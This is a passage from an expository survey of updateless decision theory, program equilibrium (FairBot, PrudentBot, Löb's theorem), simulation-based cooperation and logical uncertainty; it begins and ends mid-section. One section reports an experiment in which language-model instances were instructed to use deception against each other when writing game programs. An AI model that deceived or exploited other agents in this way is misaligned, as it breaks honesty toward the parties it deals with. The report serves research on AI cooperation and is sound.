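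If the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in the others, U(E) can take the form w₁u₁(E₁) + w₂u₂(E₂) + …, where the weights serve as the prior probabilities of the worlds. These weights stay the same whatever input the agent receives, which is why the theory is called "updateless". Dai remarked that Yudkowsky's theory was causal in form, whereas his own was closer to evidential, because a UDT agent conditions on its output rather than intervening on a node.

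### The counterfactual mugging

Not updating makes a difference in a problem that Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, posted in March 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000 only if it predicts she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money.

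Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying costs her $100. Under CDT and EDT she refuses. She also refuses under TDT, because the result of the toss does not depend on her computation, so she cannot treat that result as open. A UDT agent still gives the heads world half the weight, so she pays.

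The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. If it is right with probability a, paying is worth $5,000a − $50 and refusing is worth $5,000(1 − a), so paying is better when a is greater than 0.505.

An EDT agent would agree to pay if asked before she saw the coin. A CDT agent would agree only if asked before the predictor examined her, since after that her decision could no longer affect the prediction. Both would therefore like to commit in advance to a payment that they would later refuse to make. They could justify paying without UDT if the predictor works by simulating the agent, because she might be the simulation, in which case her answer does help to cause the $10,000 payment.

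The result also depends on the agent's prior. If her prior probability of heads is h, she should pay when $10,000h is greater than $100(1 − h), or when h is above 1/101. In September 2009, Yudkowsky gave this as a reason for not yet adopting UDT. He suggested that if a well-calibrated predictor regularly offers good bets, an agent would want to accept them even when her own prior differs from the predictor's. Another contributor replied that UDT already allows for this. The agent weighs the probability that the coin lands heads *and* the predictor makes the offer, so a prior on which the predictor is trustworthy favours accepting.

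A UDT agent still uses evidence. Dai illustrated this with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw the agent states the probability that the next ball is red. The agent scores best on average by stating accurate probabilities, so its best policy is to give the number of red balls left divided by the total number left. It therefore starts at 1/2 and moves to 4/9 if the first ball is red, as if it had updated.

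The two problems differ in what the payoffs depend on. Suppose the payoff after each observation o depends only on what the agent does after o. A policy π that prescribes the act π(o) after each o then has expected utility Σₒ P(o) · V(o, π(o)), where V is the average payoff given the observation and the act. The agent can maximise each term separately, so the best policy prescribes the same acts as updating on each observation and then choosing the best act. In the counterfactual mugging, the payoff after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails, so the agent cannot maximise the terms separately.

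### Choosing a whole policy

Dai found a flaw in his first version, now called UDT1, and corrected it in February 2010. The flaw appears when one copy of an agent receives the number 1 and another receives the number 2. Each must choose option A or B without communicating, and they win a prize only if they choose differently.

In UDT1, the copy that sees the number 1 compares returning A on input 1 with returning B on input 1. The better choice depends on what the program returns on input 2, and nothing in the problem favours either option. If the copy thinks A and B are equally likely on input 2, its own options are tied. The other copy faces the same tie, so if the program breaks ties alphabetically, both copies choose A and win nothing.

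The corrected version, UDT1.1, evaluates complete mappings from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would have histories E if the agent implemented the mapping f. The agent chooses f to maximise

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

and only then looks up the output for its input. The two copies have four mappings to consider: A on both numbers, B on both, A on 1 and B on 2, or B on 1 and A on 2. The last two win the prize. Both copies do the same calculation before using their numbers, so even if they break the tie alphabetically, they select the same winning mapping.

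UDT1 can also fail without a tie. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and asks whether she wants $10 or $20. It also simulates what she would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and pays her the amount she asked for only if the two answers match. If she thinks her counterpart would say $10 with probability t, asking for $10 is worth $10t and asking for $20 is worth $20(1 − t). She therefore asks for $10 if t is above 2/3, so an agent who is confident that she would ask for $10 either way will be right. A UDT1.1 agent compares the policies directly and asks for $20 whichever way the coin lands.

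One contributor to LessWrong objected that UDT1 did not need correcting, because a UDT1 agent with a suitable mathematical intuition would succeed in Dai's example. Another called this cheating, since it amounts to choosing the right answers first and then calling them intuition. Both were right in a sense, because UDT1 allows the agent to succeed but doesn't explain why it would. UDT1.1 does explain this, but it requires far more computation. With two possible outputs and 100 possible inputs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ mappings to compare, so UDT1.1 defines the best choice without giving a practical way to find it.

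According to an account that Timelines Wiki quotes, Gauthier had already advocated choosing whole policies in 1994, and Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied the idea to an infinite decision problem in 2004.

Stuart Armstrong developed a parallel theory for agents who don't know which of several copies they are. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) applied it to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake Beauty on Monday, and if a fair coin landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should assign heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. Armstrong instead asks what she should do, which depends on how her copies value one another. Suppose that each time she wakes, she can pay x for a ticket worth 1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about the total winnings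 of all her wakings, always buying is worth −x/2 + (1 − x), so she should buy when x is below 2/3. If she cares about the average, always buying is worth 1/2 − x, so she should buy when x is below 1/2.

For agents who are not identical, Armstrong relies on "self-confirming linkings". These are beliefs about how the agents' decisions are related, and they become true if the agents hold them. He describes his theory as the anthropic version of UDT.

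### Games with several players

UDT1.1 coordinates the two numbered copies because they run the same program and have the same goal, but agents with different programs and different goals have no common policy to optimise. In a LessWrong discussion in September 2009, Dai wrote that UDT seemed to solve every case of time inconsistency involving one agent, but that it was still an open problem how UDT agents would act in games with several players. He thought solving this problem required a theory of logical uncertainty that could be used to work out how the outputs of different agents are correlated.

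He gave the example of a game in which A decides whether to cheat B, and B then decides whether to punish A. B would like to commit to punishing, but once A has cheated, punishing him only makes her worse off. If A can predict B accurately, a UDT agent in B's position punishes, because being an agent who punishes makes A less likely to cheat. But A can reason the same way. If he cheats no matter what he predicts B will do, B may foresee this and see no point in being an agent who punishes.

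Both outcomes are Nash equilibria of the original game. Game theorists usually exclude the one with the threat because B would have no reason to carry it out when the time came. That reason no longer applies under UDT, and Dai acknowledged that the theory offers no other. An agent that refuses to update can keep its commitments, but so can its opponent, and UDT does not determine whose commitment prevails.

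A list of open questions in the comments under cousin_it's *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) includes a similar problem. Two players each write down a share of $10, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than $10. Two superintelligent players could presumably settle on $5 each. A human playing against one of them could demand $9, expecting the opponent to predict this and settle for $1, in which case being better at prediction would be a disadvantage.

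### More TDT agents than CDT agents

Dai also found a case, later known as 2TDT-1CDT, in which CDT agents do better than TDT agents. In the original version, which he posted in a comment under Yudkowsky's summary, an agent submits a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma. Its opponent is one of two TDT programs, which cannot modify themselves. All the programs know what the agent submitted, but none knows which opponent it is facing. The payoffs are 5 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0.

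If the agent submits a CDT program, each TDT program has an even chance of facing the other TDT program or the CDT program. Cooperating has an expected payoff of ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5. Defecting has a payoff of 1, because the other TDT program would defect too. Both TDT programs therefore cooperate, and the CDT program defects and gets 6. If the agent submits a TDT program, every program cooperates and gets 5. Even an agent who follows TDT should therefore submit a CDT program.

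The same thing happens in a large population. Suppose 90% of the agents use TDT and 10% use CDT, and they are paired at random to play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. No agent can tell which kind she is playing against. A TDT agent knows that the other TDT agents will decide as she does, so she compares the first two rows of the table.

| | Average for TDT agents | Average for CDT agents |
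|---|---|---|
| **TDT agents cooperate** | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| **TDT agents defect** | 1 | 1 |
| **Agents can recognise each other's type** | 1.9 | 1 |

Cooperation gives TDT agents 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is better than 1, so they cooperate. The CDT agents get 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. In the last row, TDT agents cooperate only with one another, much like Gauthier's constrained maximisers, and the CDT agents lose their advantage.

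More generally, if a share s of the population uses TDT, the TDT agents get 2s by cooperating and the CDT agents get 2s + 1. Cooperating is worthwhile for the TDT agents as long as s is above 1/2. If the more successful type multiplied faster, the share of TDT agents would fall until they no longer had a reason to cooperate.

This means TDT agents can be taunted for being poor, as causal theorists have been. A TDT agent can reply, much as Lewis did, that the 2.8 was never available to her. If she defected, the other TDT agents would too, and nobody would be left to exploit. This gives a TDT agent a good reason not to defect, but it gives a CDT agent no reason to become a TDT agent.

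In his reply to Dai, Yudkowsky said that the original version was not the kind of problem he had designed TDT for, because the payoffs depend on which kind of program the agent submits and not only on what it does. He also suggested that the TDT programs might defect whenever someone submitted a CDT program, to discourage such submissions. Whether that would work depends on who "acts first" when each side is responding to predictions of the other, and he considered this another open problem. He thought a small group whose choices are correlated only with one another's might get away with defecting. But if every small group reasoned this way, their choices would all be correlated, and together they would form a large group.

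Nesov considered the puzzle resolved by 2010. Dai did not, and still called it open when he returned to the discussion under cousin_it's post 13 years later. He worried that we might be in the position of the CDT agent and, if so, should be careful not to adopt a theory like TDT or UDT or hand our decisions to an AI that follows one. He did not conclude that either theory must be wrong.

### What the theories take for granted

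UDT is fully defined once it is given a utility function and a mathematical intuition M. The agent then picks the option with the highest expected utility. But McAllister notes that the formalism doesn't specify how M works, and most of the difficulty is in specifying that.

M has to determine what would happen if S returned each of its possible outputs. S is a fixed program, so it returns only one of them on a given input, and the supposition that it returns any other is mathematically false. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a falsehood. If S returns "keep", then "if S returns 'send', the agent gets a million" and "if S returns 'send', the agent gets nothing" are both true. To choose well, an agent needs a logical counterfactual that makes only the sensible statement true. Dai did not claim to have one. He called mathematical uncertainty an open problem and assumed that the agent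 had a subroutine for dealing with it.

TDT has the same gap in another place. Its rules for intervening on a node are exact once the causal graph is drawn. But an arrow from the agent's computation to a prediction already means that the prediction would have been different if the output had been. The description of Newcomb's problem supplies this dependence, whereas for agents who have never met, somebody would have to derive it. Drescher made a related point about UDT in the discussion under cousin_it's post: even if UDT defines when one thing depends on another, that doesn't show the definition is the right one for making decisions.

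Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, treat policy selection and logical counterfactuals as separate insights. One can accept either without the other. TDT relies on logical counterfactuals but still updates on what the agent has seen. Conversely, a causal decision theorist who commits to a policy before anyone predicts her can choose the whole policy using only ordinary causal counterfactuals.

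The prior is also an assumption. In the worked examples, whoever poses the problem supplies it, usually as a fair coin. For the general case, Dai proposed that the agent should have preferences about all mathematical structures, since they might all exist physically. Cousin_it used the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to worlds that a shorter program can generate, but no program can calculate it exactly. The theory does not ensure that two distant agents have the same prior, or that either agent's M correctly represents the link between them, even if both follow UDT1.1 perfectly. By late 2010, some LessWrong contributors had begun to replace M with something more definite, a search for proofs about what follows from the agent's own output.

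## Agents that can read each other's source code, 1984 to 2026

TDT and UDT assume that one agent's choice can depend on another's, but neither includes a way to show that it does. This dependence can be proved when the agents are programs and each receives the other's source code before acting. The subject's firmest results are about this setting.

The idea of agents that can read each other's source code dates from the 1980s. Ken Binmore, who criticized the fallacy of the twins, suggested that computer programs playing a game could exchange their code beforehand, though he still considered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) with a program it calls CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise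 defects.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) built a general theory around such programs. Each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs, and a computer runs them all. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player could do better by changing only their own program. Two CliqueBots are an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each player gets 2, but if one of them submits any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1.

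A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, and each player's choice has a causal effect on what the other player's program reads. The players who submit the programs therefore don't need a new decision theory here.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff that the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can:

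vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where s₋ᵢ stands for the others' strategies, which may be random. If players can reach a set of payoffs by randomising independently, those payoffs occur in some program equilibrium exactly when each player gets at least her threat point. To prove this, Tennenholtz gave all the players the same program. If all the texts match, the program plays its part in the target outcome. If one player's text differs, the others' programs hold that player to her threat point.

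The threat point in the prisoner's dilemma is 1, so the theorem permits very unequal deals. For example, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates half the time. The first then expects 1 and the second 2.5, and neither can gain by changing her program.

The equilibria in this proof are fragile because the programs compare source code as text. Two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one has an extra comment in its code, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz and colleagues compared a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Agents that developed separately would have almost no chance of having identical code.

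### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A more flexible program could simulate its opponent and copy its move. But if two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

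When two FairBots meet, both searches succeed, even though each seems to depend on the other. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem states that if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove □p → p, where □p means "there is a proof of p", then it can also prove p.

Let p be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If there is a proof of p, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes p true. This follows from FairBot's code, so □p → p is provable. By Löb's theorem, p is provable too, so both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

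Löb's theorem itself rests on a sentence that refers to its own provability:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "□Ψ → p". A standard result in logic guarantees that such a sentence exists.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then □Ψ → p has a proof, because it is equivalent to Ψ. So does □Ψ, because the system can check the proof of Ψ. Together these give a proof of p, so □Ψ → □p.
3. We assumed □p → p, so □Ψ → p.
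4. Step 3 is equivalent to Ψ, so we have proved Ψ. The system can therefore prove □Ψ, and by step 3 it can prove p.

The argument also works when the two programs differ. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates and B that the second does. Their code gives □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make both true, so by Löb's theorem both are provable. According to Barasz and colleagues, Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that FairBots cooperate.

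Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different axioms. For example, one that assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent will cooperate with one that assumes it is inconsistent. It is enough that both can prove every theorem of some common system to which Löb's theorem applies, and that the common system can prove that they can.

### PrudentBot and the search for a best program

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a real flaw. They give the example of someone with a cold who would rather stay home and not infect anyone. The virus could mutate and make her much sicker, so by staying mild it is "cooperating" with her in a sense, but hardly anyone would feel obliged to repay it by going out and infecting friends.

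They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates if it can prove two things about its opponent:

- the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

For the second proof, PrudentBot needs an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove this itself. Without the extra axiom, PrudentBot could not cooperate even with itself.

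The table gives the payoff to the program in each row.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column. Barasz and colleagues studied what they call modal agents, programs that act only on what they can prove about others' behaviour. They showed that such an agent can't tell FairBot from CooperateBot without checking how its opponent treats a third party, because both provably cooperate with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot.

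No program is best against every opponent, however. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everything except X. Restricting the field to modal agents doesn't help much. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. There are also slow versions of FairBot that need stronger axioms before they will cooperate, and any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with the slowest of them. Barasz and colleagues thought a TrollBot was unlikely to come up in practice, but they couldn't turn this into a formal standard of optimality.

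They claimed only that sufficiently intelligent agents could possibly cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Asked whether such agents would cooperate, they answered "no, not yet", because perfectly reliable exchange of source code is very artificial.

### Limits on proof search

These results treat the programs as logical formulas that can draw on proofs of any length, whereas a real computer has to stop searching at some point. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for programs that do stop. Write □ₖp for "there is a proof of p with at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about a program with search limit k. Suppose the system can prove that, for every k,

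□_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

where f(k) grows fast enough. Then there is a threshold above which the system can prove p(k) for every k. In an efficient proof system, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of symbols it takes to write k down.

Two FairBots with the same sufficiently large limit therefore cooperate. The result extends to a broad class of programs that cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that their opponent will cooperate, even if their code and limits differ. Critch reported that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists had tried to predict what two FairBots would do, and all either guessed defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

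Critch used this result to criticise CDT. Suppose two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Printing "defect" in one room would have no effect on the other, so CDT seems to favour it. Critch replies that a program cannot defect while FairBot cooperates with it, since FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects. A causal theorist can accept this, because each program's code affected the other's answer when the other read it. She sees submitting FairBot as another case of committing before a predictor examines her.

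In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) found that programs of this kind are hard to predict even when everyone can read the code. They compared FairBot, which they call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), with its mirror image, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection").

Two CUPODs with a large search limit defect against each other, although CUPOD looks kinder because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by the bounded Löb theorem such a proof exists, and both find it. With a limit of ten characters, CUPOD can't prove even that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and is exploited, but with a limit of a billion characters it finds the proof and defects.

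Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions might behave similarly. Transparency could lead two organisations to start defecting if they cooperate only because they don't understand each other, but it could benefit them if each is ready to cooperate as soon as it can verify that the other is too.

Two programs can cooperate even if neither is certain that the other will. In one version, each program searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. If the search limits are large and q is at least 0.5, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q = 0.95.

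Their paper lists ten open problems, some of them surprisingly basic. They conjecture that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but they can't prove it. The two programs are not exact mirror images, because the proof checker inside each one treats "cooperate" and "defect" as different strings. An argument that relies on symmetry and on DUPOC being unexploitable therefore falls short of a proof. They also ask whether a version of PrudentBot with limited search exists, and whether two DUPOCs could finish their searches on an ordinary computer.

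Searching for a proof by checking every possible text in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the proof's length. Programs that start with the known proof that they cooperate finish almost at once, but their designers have done the reasoning in advance, so an implementation that can handle unfamiliar opponents would be a better test.

### Proof-based UDT and the 5 and 10 problem

A program can also base its choice on what that choice implies. Critch and colleagues describe a program, DIMCID, that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Two DIMCID programs defect against each other when their proof-search limits are large. The conditional is true because neither program cooperates, so we can't infer from it what would happen if one did.

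Proof-based UDT runs into the same difficulty. It replaces the mathematical intuition M in UDT with a search for proofs. Let A be the agent's program and U a program that computes its payoff, possibly by running A. For each act a, the agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form

"if A returns a, then U returns u",

and then takes the act with the highest u. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor runs an exact copy of A, the code implies that one box yields $1,000,000 and both yield $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box, and nobody has to draw a causal graph.

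The 5 and 10 problem shows what can go wrong. An agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its payoff is the value of the bill. Suppose it tests candidate statements one at a time, looking for a proof of each up to some large length, and acts on the first statement it can prove. The first candidate happens to be

P: "If I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0."

If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes the $5. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second half, since its antecedent is false. A proof of P would therefore make P true. This can be proved from the agent's code, so if the search limit is large enough, P is provable by the bounded Löb theorem, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

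P is true, so the proof system has made no mistake. The problem is using this kind of conditional to compare acts. If the agent had tested the sensible statement first, it would have proved that statement quickly and taken the $10. A designer could set that order here, but only by knowing the right answer beforehand.

The proposed repair adds a rule that LessWrong contributors call "playing chicken with the universe". For each possible act, the agent first looks for a proof that it won't take that act. If it finds one, it immediately takes the act. A consistent system can't contain such a proof, because the agent would then refute it by acting.

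The rule blocks the proof of P. The payoff program gives an easy proof that taking the $10 yields 10. Combined with the second half of P, this would prove that the agent does not take the $10. If the initial search covers somewhat longer proofs than the main one, the agent would find this proof and take the $10, contradicting it. Any proof of P short enough for the main search would therefore make the system inconsistent. As long as the system is consistent, the agent can only prove the sensible statement, so it takes the $10.

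This prevents the agent from proving that it won't take an act, but the remaining conditionals can still be strange. In the troll bridge puzzle, an agent can stay put and get 0, or cross a bridge and get 10. If the agent crosses and its proof system is inconsistent, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10. The agent follows the chicken rule and otherwise crosses only if it can prove that crossing yields 10.

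Let S be the statement "if I cross, I get −10", and suppose S has a proof. If the agent still crosses, it has proved either that it would stay or that crossing yields 10. In the second case, that result and S together imply that it would stay. Either way, the system proves that the agent stays although it crosses, so the system is inconsistent and the troll destroys the bridge. A proof of S would thus make S true, so S is provable by Löb's theorem. The agent therefore stays, even if its proof system is consistent and the bridge would have held.

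This is hard to accept, since crossing a bridge can't make arithmetic inconsistent. So the chicken rule handles simple cases like the two bills but doesn't provide a general theory of logical counterfactuals. The approach also requires the agent to have exact code for itself and its world. More reasoning power can even hurt an agent, as in "agent simulates predictor", where the agent can work out everything a weaker predictor will do.

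### Simulating the opponent

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2019) found a way for programs to simulate each other without running forever. His program, εGroundedFairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move.

When two of these programs meet, each simulation stops with probability ε and otherwise starts another. The chance that the chain continues past n programs is therefore (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The average length is 1/ε, or 20 programs if ε is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both players cooperate with probability 1.

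Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the earlier "rounds" take place inside the simulation. With the payoffs used so far, an opponent that cooperates with probability c expects

2[ε + (1 − ε)c] + (1 − c).

This payoff rises with c if ε is below 1/2, so the best reply is to cooperate. The program's unconditional cooperation does make it slightly exploitable. DefectBot exploits it with probability ε and gets 1 + 2ε on average, instead of 1.

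Simulation has a practical advantage over proof when the opponent is something like a large neural network, which a program can run but may be unable to prove much about. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) explains that the two approaches are also compatible. If FairBot cooperates with εGroundedFairBot, then εGroundedFairBot is certain to cooperate, either outright or by copying FairBot. A proof that εGroundedFairBot cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, and so would make εGroundedFairBot cooperate too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and both programs cooperate.

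Oesterheld extended the method to other two-player games by turning strategies for the repeated game into programs for a single round. With three players, however, the number of simulations can grow without end. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is nearly two when ε is small.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that simulating one randomly chosen opponent is not always enough. In its example, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing or move 3 units from either of them to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, each player gets 6.

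If player 2 defects, the others can limit her payoff to 5, but only if player 3 also defects and player 1 takes 3 from player 2. Player 1 must therefore know whom to punish. But if he simulates player 2 and sees her defect, she may have defected first, or she may be punishing player 3 because she simulated player 3 and saw a defection.

Their solution gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats this count, T, as the number of earlier rounds. If T is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates every player in each earlier round, giving them the sequence with numbers removed from the start. The simulated programs can't tell that they are in a simulation. The simulations are never more than T levels deep, so the process ends, and each program can then determine who defected first.

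With shared randomness, these programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than her threat point. Without it, they reach many more outcomes than Oesterheld's original programs, but Cooper and colleagues proved that no simulation-based programs of the kind they consider can reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Exactly which outcomes such programs can reach without shared randomness is an open question. Cooper and colleagues did prove a folk theorem without shared randomness for games in which each player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions. Treutlein's model of distant agents has this form, so the lack of shared randomness may matter less there.

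The AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) discusses the efficiency of these programs and their tendency to cooperate with CooperateBot.

### Language models in open-source games

Until recently, nearly all of this work concerned programs that people had written to prove a theorem. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read and write such programs.

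The researchers first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To check that the models weren't relying on familiar names, they also removed comments and disguised the names of the strategies, then replaced nearly all other names in the code with random strings. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for some of the models.

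| Model | Original code | Strategy names disguised | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| **GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step** | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| **Mistral Small, reasoning step by step** | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| **Mistral Small, answering directly** | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

The better models evidently followed the logic of the code, though they were less accurate on strategies that use randomness. The task is much easier than FairBot's because the opponent's behaviour is fixed and its code does not refer to the model making the prediction.

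In a second experiment, instances of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Some instances were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds of a game. Each instance then saw the results and its opponent's program, and wrote a new program. This happened ten times in each run, with ten runs for every pairing.

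The deceptive models attempted exploitation most often but did not do much better than their opponents. Programs examined their opponent's code much more in the first stage than in later ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models soon settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to past moves without reading any code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, both an entirely cooperative population and an entirely deceptive one were stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the plain payoff maximisers took over whatever the starting mix.

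These results are weak evidence for program equilibrium in particular. The programs play repeated games, where cooperation is possible without readable code, and they largely stopped reading each other's code. A test with a single round and no later revisions would help show whether the cooperation comes from readable code or from repetition. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment in which reinforcement-learning agents that were transparent to each other did not cooperate.

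### From readable code to distant agents

The theorems show that agents can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma without being copies of each other, and that an agent can reason about an opponent who is reasoning about it without an infinite regress. Both results matter for acausal interactions, but program games assume that each agent has the other's exact code, which distant civilisations have no way to send each other.

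A civilisation would instead have to work out what its counterparts are like, and would probably end up with a wide range of possibilities. FairBot isn't designed for this case, because it cooperates only after proving something about a particular program, and a proof about the wrong program is useless. The probabilistic version of DUPOC doesn't solve the problem either, because it allows for uncertainty about what the opponent will do but still needs the opponent's code.

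The agents would also need compatible ways of reasoning. For the bounded results, Critch and colleagues require agents that can represent computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about how much effort a derivation takes. They expect generally intelligent agents to have these abilities. That is plausible, but an agent could have these abilities and still not use what it proves the way FairBot does. Simulation doesn't require a common proof system, but it requires a sufficiently accurate model of the other agent and enough computing power to run it.

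Critch and colleagues point out that Nash equilibrium also depends on players understanding one another. If two players can become confident that both will follow a particular equilibrium, they may well know enough to reveal commitments and do better. This argument is little help to agents who never communicate, because it casts doubt on the standard prediction without making cooperation any easier to achieve.

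Even with perfect transparency, the folk theorems allow a wide range of outcomes. Barasz and colleagues noted that in games with several reasonable compromises, versions of FairBot still have to agree on one, and programs that seek different compromises may fail to reach any.

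## Agents uncertain about mathematics and about each other, 2015 to 2026

A civilisation that doesn't have its partner's source code can't prove what the partner will do. Even an agent with the code may be unable to finish the calculation, or may find that the other agent is predicting her. She needs probabilities for what computations will output, including computations that contain predictions of her own choice.

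Standard probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts that can be proved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from every other statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability make a statement's consequences at least as probable as the statement itself, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners who haven't worked out the digit are uncertain about it even though logic settles it, a state called logical uncertainty.

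So an agent who wants to predict a similar agent may face a calculation that is too long, circular, or both. The earliest result below removed the circularity by assuming unlimited computing power.

### Reflective oracles

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's code. If the first is going to choose heads, the second predicts this and chooses tails, but then the first predicts that and chooses tails too. They can't both predict correctly and choose the best response, because only one can win. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither program ever finishes.

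Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, escaped the circle with an imaginary device that sometimes answers at random. An oracle here is a black box that programs can consult. A program submits a query made up of a program M and a probability p, and the oracle answers 1 or 0. M may itself consult the oracle. If M always halts and returns 0 or 1, a *reflective* oracle obeys these rules:

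- if M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1;
- if M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0;
- if the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or pick one at random.

A program can ask an oracle whether the program itself is more likely than not to return 1, and then return the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program also returns 1 half the time, and the oracle may randomise in exactly that case. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a single oracle can satisfy the rules for all programs at once.

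An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two acts, 0 and 1. Let u(a) be her expected utility if she does a, on a scale from 0 to 1. She writes a program E that returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2,

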